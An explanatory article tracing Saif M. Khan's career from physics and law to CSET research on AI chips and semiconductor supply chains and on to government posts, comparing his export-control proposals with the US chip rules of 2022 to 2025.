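# Saif M. Khan's career in AI chip policy

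## Education, legal work and arrival at CSET

Saif M. Khan is a researcher and former US official who works on computer chips, artificial intelligence and export controls, which require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. He trained as a physicist and practised intellectual property law before studying the chip industry at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. He has since worked on technology policy at the White House National Security Council, for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and for the Secretary of Commerce. He is now a Distinguished Technology Fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank.

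Khan holds a bachelor's degree (cum laude) and a master's degree in physics from Wayne State University, and a law degree (cum laude) from Ohio State University's Moritz College of Law. According to CSET's biography, he practised intellectual property law for ten years. His employers included Hewlett-Packard, other technology companies and the law firm Brinks Gilson & Lione, and some of his work was for software businesses that had machine learning products.

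He most likely moved from law to policy at CSET during the centre's first year. It opened in early 2019, and his first paper for it came out that December. Biographies published by CSET, IFP and the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), where he was later a visiting professor, do not give the date he joined the centre.

### The think tank and its funder

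Georgetown announced CSET on 28 February 2019. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave the centre $55 million over five years, and Luke Muehlhauser gave the funder's account the day of the announcement in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). The grant made CSET the largest US centre for AI and policy, according to Georgetown's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He argued that the centre was needed because officials wanted far more analysis of AI than anyone was supplying.

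Open Philanthropy openly described the risks of funding CSET on its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). The funder thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. It also worried that a think tank linking AI to security might lead to regulation too early. Khan's work was related to both concerns. He studied AI policy, semiconductor supply chains, China's chip industry and US trade policy, and his first paper was about using regulation to keep a competitive advantage. He thought the advantage could itself be a safeguard. On a Brookings Institution podcast, *Global China's Advanced Technology Ambitions* (2020), he said that if China had to import its advanced chips, the democracies exporting them might be able to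 prevent arms races.

Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, including smaller sums from the Hewlett Foundation and others. The centre also aimed to prepare its staff for government jobs, and several, including Khan, later worked at the National Security Council.

### Papers and coauthors

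Khan's first CSET paper, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States and its Allies* (2019), is a brief of a few pages with no co-authors. In the acknowledgments he thanked Carrick Flynn, Alexander Mann and Dahlia Peterson, among others, and by January 2021 he had co-written work with all three.

Khan published two joint papers in April 2020. He and Mann wrote *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter*, a primer on the technology and its economics, and CSET issued a short companion to it, *Why AI Chips Matter*. He wrote *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, a case for export controls, with Flynn, a lawyer who had helped to start the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. Brookings published that paper in partnership with CSET. Khan discussed chipmaking equipment on the Brookings podcast of 28 April 2020. Remco Zwetsloot,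 another CSET fellow, was also a guest and discussed his own paper on China's efforts to train and recruit technical talent.

In October 2020 Khan published *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, a guide to the rules then in force, again as sole author. Two companion reports followed in January 2021. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, written with Mann and Peterson, maps who makes what. (CSET's web page for it credits only Khan, but the report itself lists all three.) *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which Khan wrote alone, contains the policy recommendations. Khan wrote the last of the series, *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, with Peterson and Will Hunt. It came out in March 2021 and covers what could help Chinese toolmakers catch up. CSET's list of his work also includes a piece on multilateral controls on chips and the equipment for making them.

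### From design software to finished chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can hold billions of transistors, the switches that do its calculations. An AI chip does the calculations AI systems need much faster and more cheaply than a general-purpose processor. Developers typically train AI systems on a type of AI chip called a graphics processing unit, or GPU. In his 2019 brief, Khan noted that training a leading AI system at the time, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, could cost tens of millions of dollars on AI chips, and orders of magnitude more on less advanced and less specialised chips.

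Making a single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and 70 or more border crossings, according to Khan, Mann and Peterson. The first stage is design, in which engineers decide what the chip has to do, draw up a scheme of connected components, turn the scheme into a physical layout and check that the layout will work. Until the 1970s they drew all this by hand. Chips now have billions of components, too many to draw by hand, so engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software. They also license ready-made blocks of design, known as core IP, from other firms.

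The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips. Intel manufactures its designs in its own fabs. AMD and Nvidia have no fabs and pay a foundry, a fab that makes chips for outside customers. The leading foundry is TSMC of Taiwan.

A fab builds circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a deposition tool adds a film of material, which is then coated with light-sensitive photoresist. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate, called a photomask, and the light dissolves parts of the photoresist to leave the pattern behind. An etching tool carves that pattern into the film. Other machines strip off the remaining photoresist and polish the surface flat, and the cycle repeats, for dozens of layers in some chips. Inspection tools check for errors throughout. Another plant, often owned by a different company, then cuts the wafer into separate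 chips, mounts each on a frame with wires, seals it in a protective case and tests it.

Khan and his coauthors estimated how much each step contributes to the value of the industry and which countries' firms supply it, using data for 2019:

| Step | Share of industry value | US | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | 1.5% | 96% | <1% | 3% | 0% | 0% | <1% |
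| Core IP | 0.9% | 52% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 43% | 2% |
| Wafers | 2.5% | 0% | 10% | 56% | 16% | 14% | 4% |
| Fab tools | 14.9% | 44% | 2% | 29% | <1% | 23% | 1% |
| Chip design | 29.8% | 47% | 19% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 5% |
| Fabrication | 38.4% | 33% | 22% | 10% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Packaging and testing tools | 2.4% | 23% | 9% | 44% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Packaging and testing | 9.6% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 29% | 5% | 14% |
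| Whole chain | 100% | 39% | 16% | 14% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

The figures classify firms by the location of their headquarters, so an American company's plant in China counts as American. They also combine the newest fabs with the oldest. US firms had a third of all fabrication, but none of them ran a leading-edge foundry. A step's share of the industry's value also doesn't measure how much depends on it. EDA software accounts for a very small share, but nobody can design a modern chip without it, and almost all of it is American. Khan uses the word "chokepoint" for an input like this, which advanced chips require and only the United States and its allies can supply.

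New fabs differ from old ones in their node, the generation of manufacturing they can manage. Nodes are named after a length in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre, and a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips. Node names long ago stopped matching any measurement on the chip, though Khan and Flynn explain the number as the size of a transistor and compare 5 nm to the length a fingernail grows in five seconds. The 90 nm node reached mass production in 2003, 45 nm in 2007, 16 nm in 2014, 7 nm in 2018 and 5 nm in 2020.

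Khan and Flynn counted 48 chipmakers that in 2019 had or planned capacity at 90 nm or below. The count fell to 26 at 45 nm and 12 at 16 nm, and at 5 nm only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were left. China's most advanced chipmaker, SMIC, had just begun to make small numbers of chips at 14 nm. Cost explains much of the drop in the number of companies. Khan and Flynn put the cost of a state-of-the-art fab at more than $10 billion; on the podcast the same month, Khan said about $20 billion.

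As much as 80 per cent of that goes on chipmaking equipment, and firms from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands sell over 90 per cent of the world's supply. Lithography machines are the most complex and expensive kind. Two companies, ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon of Japan, sell the DUV immersion lithography machines that fabs use between 45 nm and 7 nm (Khan's papers call them ArF immersion tools). Only ASML sells the newer EUV lithography machines, which cost more than $100 million each and which a fab needs for mass production at 5 nm and below. Chinese toolmakers have since gained ground in other equipment but remain far behind in lithography, according to two CSET analysts whose findings the centre summarises in *China Lags in Chip Lithography, Influential DC Think Tank Says*.

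### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most American export controls. In his October 2020 report, Khan described two layers of these controls for chips. The first covers specific goods. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, based on a list agreed by the 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and an exporter needs a licence to send an item controlled for China to any buyer there. The second covers particular buyers and uses. BIS had about 180 Chinese companies and institutions on its Entity List in 2020, and it can require a licence for almost anything an American firm might sell them, including goods not on the control list. Similar rules cover military buyers and uses.

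Whether an exporter gets a license depends heavily on the review policy. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale on its merits, and they had mostly approved sales of listed chip technology to China. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the exporter persuades them to make an exception. Depending on the technology, BIS, the State Department or an office in the Defense Department may decide, and the Defense office is the most likely to refuse. Approvals for China took four to five weeks on average between 2014 and 2018, and nearly seven weeks in 2019.

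A presumption of denial can force a factory to shut down, as happened at Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker. BIS applied one to the company in 2018 over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing its machines. Staff from the US equipment maker Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, and engineers from ASML and two other American suppliers left soon after. Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

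BIS can also require a licence for an item that a foreign company makes abroad with certain controlled American technology, under the foreign-produced direct product rule. In 2020 BIS wrote a stricter version of the rule for the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, barring Huawei from obtaining chips from any fab that used American equipment.

The control list was much looser than these cases suggest. It did not include GPUs in 2020, so a Chinese company not on the Entity List could generally buy the main chips for training AI without a licence. Etching tools, which American firms do sell, had come off the list in 2016. In 2018 exporters filed only seven licence applications for chipmaking equipment going to China, and officials approved them all.

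The list included lithography machines with a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less. The regulation defined that size as the wavelength of the machine's light times 0.35, divided by the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can take in). The best immersion machines use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives a size of about 50 nm (193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35), so the control did not cover them, even though fabs use them to make 7 nm chips.

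In an endnote to the October 2020 report, Khan worked out that the list did not cover these machines, the kind of detail a physicist turned lawyer would notice. In his 2019 brief and his paper with Flynn, he had assumed that it did and that officials granted licences too readily. If that had been right, switching from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial would have been enough to stop the sales. Because the machines were not on the list, governments would first have to write a new control.

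## What Khan argued at CSET about AI chips and chipmaking

In his CSET papers, Khan argued that nobody can build leading AI systems affordably without advanced, specialised chips, and that the United States and its allies could keep China dependent on them for those chips.

### Why control hardware

In *AI Chips* (April 2020), Khan and Mann focused on hardware because the US government was looking for ways to control the spread of AI, and general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets, according to CSET's summary of the report. Flynn had already called wider controls on general-purpose AI software and most datasets unnecessary in CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In an endnote to a 2021 brief, Khan wrote that a chokepoint is more robust if it is a physical object that is hard to copy, is expensive, depends on know-how learned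 on the job, and comes from only a few suppliers. This helps to explain the focus on hardware, since software and data mostly lack these features.

Hardware is only worth controlling if AI developers need a lot of it. In CSET's *Why AI Chips Matter*, Khan and Mann wrote that the computation used to train the leading systems had doubled every few months since 2012, and that computing made up nearly 30 per cent of OpenAI's costs in 2017. They put the cost of training a leading system at up to $100 million.

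Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held from the 1960s until the 2010s. It favoured general-purpose chips such as the central processing unit (CPU). Manufacturers sold CPUs in huge numbers and kept making them faster, so few buyers had reason to pay for a chip that did one job. By 2020 transistors were only a few atoms wide, and each doubling took longer and cost more. CPUs improved more slowly just as demand for AI was rising, and specialised chips began to replace them.

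AI calculations are mostly identical, predictable and independent of one another, so AI chips do many of them at once instead of one after another. The chips also use less precise numbers, which need fewer transistors, and keep more of the AI system in memory on the chip itself.

*Why AI Chips Matter* says that, over a three-year life, chips at 16 nm and below were at least 10 times as cost-effective as similar chips made with old technology. It puts specialised designs at another 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as CPUs for training AI. Multiplying the two gives a combined gain of 100 to 10,000 times. The main report gives a lower range, in which the same AI work can cost tens to thousands of times more on older AI chips or general-purpose ones.

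Khan and Mann also wrote that an AI chip 1,000 times as efficient as a CPU is equivalent to 26 years of CPU improvement. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so their figure implies that CPU efficiency doubles about every 2.6 years, or grows by 30 per cent a year. At one doubling every two years, the same gain would take 20 years. The 26-year figure also uses the top of the range. At the same pace, a chip only ten times as efficient is equivalent to less than nine years of improvement.

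Specialisation, the larger of the two gains, is also harder to withhold. Controls on fabs can deny China newer nodes, but a Chinese company that designs its own AI chip keeps the benefit of specialisation even on an older node. Khan and Mann thought Chinese designers were far behind and noted that they relied on American design software. But according to Allen's written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Huawei launched a 7 nm AI chip, the Ascend 910, in mid-2019, and Nvidia did not sell one at that node until 2020. Huawei needed TSMC to make the chip.

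Later events support the claim that computing power limits what AI companies can do. Allen quotes the chief executive of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that bans on advanced chips were. Khan and Mann had made the stronger claim that cutting-edge AI was virtually impossible without state-of-the-art chips. China's AI industry was still competitive with America's in March 2025, according to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, but this is a poor test of their claim because Nvidia had kept selling China slightly weaker chips that BIS considered nearly as good for training AI.

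### Three goals and a decision tree

In his December 2019 memo, Khan ranked lithography tools as the main chokepoint, followed by deposition, etching and process control (inspection) tools. He wrote that without advanced versions of all these, Chinese fabs would eventually fall back to 90 nm at best, while leading AI chips needed 16 nm or smaller. He left the costs of export controls on these tools to a future report.

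*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021) contains the full plan. It has three goals, in order.

1. **Slow the building of fabs.** Governments could refuse Chinese fabs lithography machines, other chipmaking equipment, or both. They could add photomasks, photoresists and the design software that supports a fab's own process.
2. **Slow the improvement of chip design.** The United States and Britain could restrict the design software and ready-made designs that Chinese chip designers license.
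3. **Control access to finished chips.** Governments could then decide which Chinese buyers got advanced chips, and for what.

The decision tree starts with the fabs, where Khan thought controls were most likely to work. If governments could not agree on those controls, or the controls failed, he recommended that they consider the design controls. These were a backup because they could hurt American software and design firms, and because users can pirate software. If either approach worked, China would still need foreign chips or designs, and governments could move on to the third goal. If only the design controls worked, governments would also have to restrict the licensing of chip designs to China, since Chinese fabs could otherwise manufacture foreign designs.

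The order of controls matters because restricting chips can be self-defeating. Flynn had warned that restricting AI chips before chipmaking equipment would probably lead China to invest in fabs and replace its imports.

For the first goal, the choice of which tools to control depended largely on whether the Dutch would take part. Controlling only lithography would be simple, because each type of machine serves a known range of nodes and a fab without one has little use for the rest of the production line. If the Netherlands refused, the United States and Japan could control other equipment, such as advanced etching and inspection tools, but the rules would be more complicated and China was more likely to be able to make those tools itself. Khan saw two advantages in controlling both lithography and the other equipment. The United States would be giving up sales of its own, which might persuade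 the Dutch and Japanese to do the same. China would also have to develop many kinds of machine at once instead of putting all its money into lithography.

Governments would also have to choose a node at which the controls began. With a limit of 28 nm, for example, China could not buy the tools for 28 nm and below and would have to rely on chips from older nodes. Khan compared four limits:

| Limit | Cost of chips outside the limit, compared with 5 nm chips | Chinese equipment market affected, 2021 | Lost gross margin for US, Japanese and Dutch firms |
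|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 5 nm | less than 2 times | $0 | minimal |

To estimate the losses, Khan started with the three countries' expected 2021 sales to fabs in China, about $12.5 billion. He applied a gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of the goods) of 45 per cent, assumed two years of depressed sales, and multiplied by the share of spending at or below each limit.

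Khan called 45 nm the boldest option, but China already had a lot of capacity at 40 nm. He expected a limit of 28 nm or 16 nm to stay effective for longer. The 16 nm limit looks like the best tradeoff in the table, because it put only about a ninth as much equipment business at risk as the 45 nm limit and China was not yet trying to build a full set of tools for that range. A 5 nm limit would do so little that he kept it as a fallback.

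### Deny the tools, sell the chips

Khan wanted to deny China the tools for making advanced chips but still allow most sales of the chips themselves. He argued that exporters should not supply the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human rights violators or anyone collaborating with the Chinese military, and that governments should broadly permit exports for peaceful, commercial uses. The October 2022 controls went further, and Khan took a stricter view in his later reports on Nvidia's chips.

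He wanted China to stay dependent on imported state-of-the-art chips because that would give the exporting democracies leverage. They could refuse particular buyers, whereas no foreign export rule could keep chips China made itself out of weapons or surveillance systems. Civilian sales would help maintain that dependence, since Chinese companies able to buy good foreign chips would have less reason to order from Chinese fabs.

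Khan also argued that a broad ban could redirect some of China's private spending on American and allied chips to Chinese chipmakers. He put that spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, compared with $15 billion a year in Chinese state subsidies to the industry. His spending figure is probably too high, since one of his own endnotes cites an estimate of less than $100 billion a year after excluding chips that leave China again inside finished products. Even so, the spending would be several times the subsidies.

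Peaceful buyers of AI chips are hard to tell from military ones. Khan proposed that sellers report who bought the chips and how many. Governments could then restrict buyers who used them for military AI, or who developed AI so unsafely or unethically that rivals might cut corners to keep up. He also pointed out that a Chinese organisation could get around any such rule by setting up a shell company in the United States and renting computing power over the internet, without importing any chips. He therefore wanted cloud companies to check the identity and plans of their largest customers.

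Khan also thought that if China ended its chip subsidies, the United States should offer lighter controls on chipmaking tools, perhaps covering only core technologies such as lithography at 16 nm and below.

All of this required allied cooperation. By Khan and colleagues' count, allied firms contributed more of the chip industry's value than American firms did, and no American company made the most important lithography machines. If Washington acted alone, Chinese fabs could often buy elsewhere. When the United States controlled satellite exports on its own, foreign companies began building satellites for the customers American firms could no longer serve. Similarly, after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, leading American chip firms lost revenue and Huawei began switching to other suppliers.

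Khan thought the Wassenaar Arrangement, which includes Russia, would be too slow. He proposed a smaller group of chip-producing countries, with public research money for the firms that lost sales. Japan announced controls on important chipmaking equipment and materials in May 2023, and the Netherlands followed with equipment controls in June, according to IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China*.

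### Self-sufficiency and lost sales

The most common objection to export controls is that a country cut off from foreign tools will learn to make its own. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, argued that the controls had sped up China's efforts to close the gap. Khan had accepted in 2021 that China might respond with more subsidies, recruitment and hacking, but he expected the controls to slow its learning more than these responses would speed it up. Foreign engineers would stop helping Chinese fabs, Chinese toolmakers would have fewer machines to take apart and copy, and fewer Chinese engineers would get experience on advanced production lines. He estimated that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines.

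Foreign suppliers taught Chinese fabs a great deal. Allen writes that before October 2022, equipment companies could help them plan factories, install machines and solve production problems. Industry sources told him that the help sometimes included contract research on advanced processes.

But controls also made China try harder to replace foreign technology. Khan noted that only 8 per cent of an initial $12.7 billion in Chinese subsidies went to equipment and materials. He took this as a sign that China would still need foreign tools, but it also shows how little China had tried to replace them. The United States gave Chinese companies a reason to try when it restricted the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. The memory-chip maker YMTC then began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on it full time, although no significant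 American controls yet applied to the company.

Allen concludes that controls increased China's desire for self-sufficiency without necessarily speeding its progress. He cites Bernstein Research, which found in 2024 that China was likely to beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but at risk of missing those for equipment and materials. He takes this to mean that China's progress depended more on how difficult a technology was than on how strictly the United States controlled it. China also came to dominate solar cells, where the United States applied no export controls. Nobody can observe how China would have done without controls on chipmaking. Still, Khan's reply looks strongest for the most complex machines, which he most wanted to control.

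The other main objection is that toolmakers would lose revenue. Khan answered that the world's demand for chips does not depend on where fabs make them. If China could not build an advanced fab, someone else would build that capacity and buy roughly the same machines. Toolmakers would lose sales for a year or two, including some funded by Chinese subsidies, but they would lose very little in the long run.

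That has held up well. ASML's chief financial officer told investors in July 2024 that the company forecast sales from global demand for wafers, whichever country processed them. Allen likewise thinks the controls changed who bought which tools without reducing total demand much. Advanced machines went to other countries, while China bought more equipment for older nodes, which Khan had not emphasised. China's purchases helped the toolmakers, but they also helped China build a very large industry in older chips.

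The same answer does not work for chips, as Khan said. He warned in 2021 that broad controls on selling them to China could do severe and irreparable harm to the American industry. ITIF made a similar argument when it criticised the restrictions on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to satisfy earlier export rules. It pointed to a $5.5 billion charge and argued that American firms need foreign sales to pay for research. Khan's warning now looks too strong, at least for AI chips. Nvidia supplied over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group, and Allen expected five American companies to invest more than $450 billion in AI in 2026. Khan could not have counted on so much domestic investment in 2021.

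### Two predictions

SMIC reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, but in 2019 the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China. Khan wrote that this limited Chinese fabs to the 7 nm node, and he and Flynn expected the limit to last for the foreseeable future. Their prediction was still right in December 2025, when Allen wrote that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nm for years and might remain there for years more.

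It was also a fairly modest one. SMIC had only reached 14 nm when Khan wrote, so the Dutch decision left the company room to advance. By his own figures, chips that a 5 nm limit would still allow cost less than twice as much as 5 nm chips. The lack of EUV machines therefore put China at little disadvantage at first, and the disadvantage grew only as other countries' fabs moved past 5 nm. His more dramatic forecast, of a retreat to 90 nm, also depended on controls on DUV immersion lithography. The Netherlands announced its equipment controls more than three years after he made that forecast, so it was never fairly tested.

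Khan also predicted that Chinese companies would be unlikely to move equipment secretly from older fabs to advanced ones. He argued that the machines fill rooms and break easily, that the manufacturers usually help to install them, and that nobody had recorded such a case in China. As a precaution, governments could inspect fabs or refuse licences to any company that also owned an advanced fab.

The evidence on this is thinner and less favourable. Allen writes that there is reason to suspect some Chinese firms of deceiving American suppliers to get advice for their advanced chipmaking. This does not show that anyone moved a machine, but it weakens one of Khan's reasons, because a supplier's engineers are a poor safeguard if a customer can mislead them about what a production line is for. In an endnote to his brief, Khan also cited a CIA estimate that the Soviet Union had acquired more than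 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment by 1986, enough for 24 fabs, and he blamed weak enforcement. The Soviet case involved getting equipment into a country, whereas Khan was discussing transfers within China, but it still shows that large, delicate machines can end up where governments don't want them.

### Testimony to the Senate

Khan testified before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 17 March 2021. His written testimony, Khan (2021), in *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China*, is more cautious about American advantages than his brief from two months earlier. He told senators that these advantages might not last, because technology changes unpredictably and China tries to "leapfrog" its rivals by investing in new approaches that make the old ones obsolete.

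Khan recommended building on two American strengths, alliances and immigration. The United States paid for 28 per cent of the world's research and development and China for 26 per cent, but the United States and six allies together paid for more than half. About half of the scientists and engineers with doctorates working in the United States were born abroad, and Khan wanted faster routes to permanent residence for such workers.

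Khan asked Congress to fund new American fabs generously and called for tighter multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. He wanted tight controls on American technology for human rights abusers, including Chinese companies that used advanced AI for surveillance, but did not ask for a general ban on selling chips to China. He also said that AI systems were fragile and prone to error, and that it was gravely risky to use them in critical systems without checking their reliability. He wanted the United States to work with its allies on AI safety and testing, and to look for ways to cooperate with China too, so that competition did not become a race to the bottom.

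## Posts at the White House, in Congress and at the Commerce Department

Khan was still at CSET when he testified to the Senate on 17 March 2021. He then became Director for Technology and National Security at the National Security Council (NSC), whose staff advise the president and coordinate security policy across the government. According to IFP's biography of him, he worked there on semiconductors, AI and quantum information technology. He also advised the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and later advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

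Khan's official biographies list these posts without dates. An online profile site dates three of them but isn't reliable. It shows him in the NSC and Commerce jobs at the same time, and it includes work at the Department of Veterans Affairs that his official biographies leave out, so it may mix his record with that of someone with the same name.

| Post | What better evidence establishes | Profile site's start date (unconfirmed) |
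|---|---|---|
| Director for Technology and National Security, NSC | After 17 March 2021 | April 2021 |
| Visiting Professor of the Practice, ARLIS | Overlapped with the NSC post | April 2022 |
| Senior Advisor, House Select Committee | No earlier than January 2023, when the House created the committee | None |
| Senior Advisor to the Commerce Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies | In post by 13 December 2023 | August 2023 |
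| Counselor to the Commerce Secretary for Critical and Emerging Technologies | Probably after July 2024 | None |

According to ARLIS's biography of Khan, his university and White House posts overlapped. He probably worked for the House committee between his NSC and Commerce jobs, but no official page confirms the order. The estimated date of his promotion to Counselor is based on Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Standards Team*, a July 2024 article about five officials. CADE's *Biden administration assembles AI expert team*, which appears to summarise that article, still lists him as Senior Adviser.

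### What he could decide

An NSC director is a staff member who prepares papers, brings officials from different departments together and tries to settle their disagreements. Directors cannot issue a regulation or refuse an export licence. If departments still disagree, the question goes to a committee of their deputy heads, and then to a committee of cabinet secretaries, known as the principals. BIS then issues the rule for chip controls.

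The October 2022 chip controls seem to have gone through this process. McCaul and Gallagher (2023), two Republican House committee chairs, asked the national security adviser whether any department had opposed the controls when deputies or principals discussed them. Gallagher chaired the select committee that Khan advised. Khan may well have worked on the controls, since chips were part of his NSC job, but the decision belonged to people several levels above him.

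At Commerce he was the Secretary's principal adviser and coordinator on AI policy, according to IFP. CADE describes him as coordinating the department's AI work and acting as a key link with Congress. *Statement of Saif Khan* (Khan, 2023), given to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 13 December 2023, describes that work across several agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was setting up the US AI Safety Institute to develop tests for the most advanced AI systems. BIS was preparing to survey developers about how they kept such systems safe and secure. Another agency was studying the risks and benefits of AI models that anyone can download, and the patent office was writing guidance on inventions made with AI's help.

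Export controls took up only a small part of the testimony. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, was formally responsible for them, though CADE includes them in the work Khan coordinated. Khan also told the committee that Commerce was drafting a rule to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, much as he had proposed in 2021.

### Colleagues from CSET

At least three other people from CSET joined the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, the centre's founding director, served simultaneously as deputy assistant to the president for national security, the NSC's coordinator for technology and deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024). Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow at CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. Khan's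 title suggests he worked under Chhabra. Ben Buchanan, another former senior fellow, held the same director title as Khan before becoming the White House special adviser for AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024).

CSET aimed to prepare people for government, so these staff moves were a success by its own standard. They also put several people from one think tank, with one main funder, close to the same decisions. This could have narrowed the range of advice senior officials heard, though officials from other departments could still object.

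Published criticism has focused more on the policies of Biden's AI team than on CSET. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* mocked the administration's approach as "Be cautious about cautiously proceeding with caution". It credited the first Trump administration with starting national AI policy, and portrayed Biden's former advisers as waiting for another chance to write it and still arguing that they were right. Chhabra is a partial exception, since he has publicly called the administration too slow.

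### The chip rules, 2022 to 2025

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted both advanced chips and the equipment for making them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductors and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that performed more than 600 trillion operations a second and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's leading chips for training AI, the A100 and H100, met both conditions.

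BIS also extended the foreign-produced direct product rule, so foreign fabs that used American technology needed a licence to make certain advanced chips for Chinese designers. Since nearly every advanced fab uses American equipment, this covered TSMC, which had made chips for the Chinese AI chip designer Biren.

Exporters needed a licence from BIS to supply chipmaking equipment to a fab in China that made processors at 16 or 14 nm or below, or memory chips past separate limits. BIS would normally refuse the licence if the fab was Chinese-owned.

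A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the control by making chips that met just one. In November 2022 it began marketing the A800, a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It followed with the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its language model.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. The new thresholds used a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, roughly its performance divided by its area, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the connection. BIS also added detail to the equipment controls. The next month, Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100 that fell below the new thresholds.

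In 2024 BIS imposed new China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, and on equipment for advanced packaging, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS also applied the foreign-produced direct product rule to more equipment and chips, which brought South Korean firms operating in China under the rule. It added 140 Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

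The AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration announced on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, went much further. Earlier rules mostly concerned China. This one covered the whole world, because Chinese companies could get advanced chips or computing power through other countries. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Tier 1**, the United States and 18 allies, could obtain chips almost freely.
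- **Tier 2**, most of the world, faced limits on the total computing power it could import. Data centre operators could get more if they met security standards, and governments could negotiate higher limits.
- **Tier 3**, which included China and Russia, faced a presumption of denial.

The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced AI models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Models that anyone could download were exempt. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, Tier 1 companies with permission to exceed the limits in Tier 2 had to keep 75 per cent of their AI computing power in Tier 1, a condition meant to keep most AI infrastructure in the United States and allied countries.

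Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it had started to rescind the rule (Akin, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025).

### The 2021 proposals and the 2022 rule

Khan's January 2021 brief and the October 2022 controls share much of their approach to chipmaking, but differ on whether to sell AI chips to China and whether to wait for allies.

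| | Khan's brief, January 2021 | BIS rule, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Node limit | Four options, with 28 nm or 16 nm likely to stay effective for longer than 45 nm | 16 or 14 nm for processors, with separate limits for memory |
| Equipment | Controls on lithography, other equipment or both, with presumed denial for Chinese fabs | Controls on equipment for advanced fabs, with presumed denial for Chinese-owned ones |
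| Finished chips | Most commercial sales allowed; sales to the military, other state bodies and rights abusers refused | A licence for any buyer in China if the chip exceeded the thresholds |
| Chips made abroad | Direct product rule, used sparingly | Direct product rule for advanced chips |
| Allies | Controls by all producing countries, or none | The United States acted first |
| Cloud computing | Checks and possible licences for large purchases | No controls |

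The most important difference is that Khan's plan allowed sales of the most powerful AI and supercomputing chips to civilian companies, while the 2022 rule had no exemption for such buyers. The rule was still far narrower than the broad chip ban he had warned about, because it covered only those chips and not ordinary processors.

The two policies also had different aims. Khan wanted leverage over how China used advanced chips. Estevez said in January 2025 that the controls were all meant to impede China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States and its allies, according to The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025). Khan had similarly told Congress in December 2023 that the latest changes were designed to limit the development of next-generation models and military AI. He was speaking for the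 department, so the testimony is weak evidence that his own view had changed.

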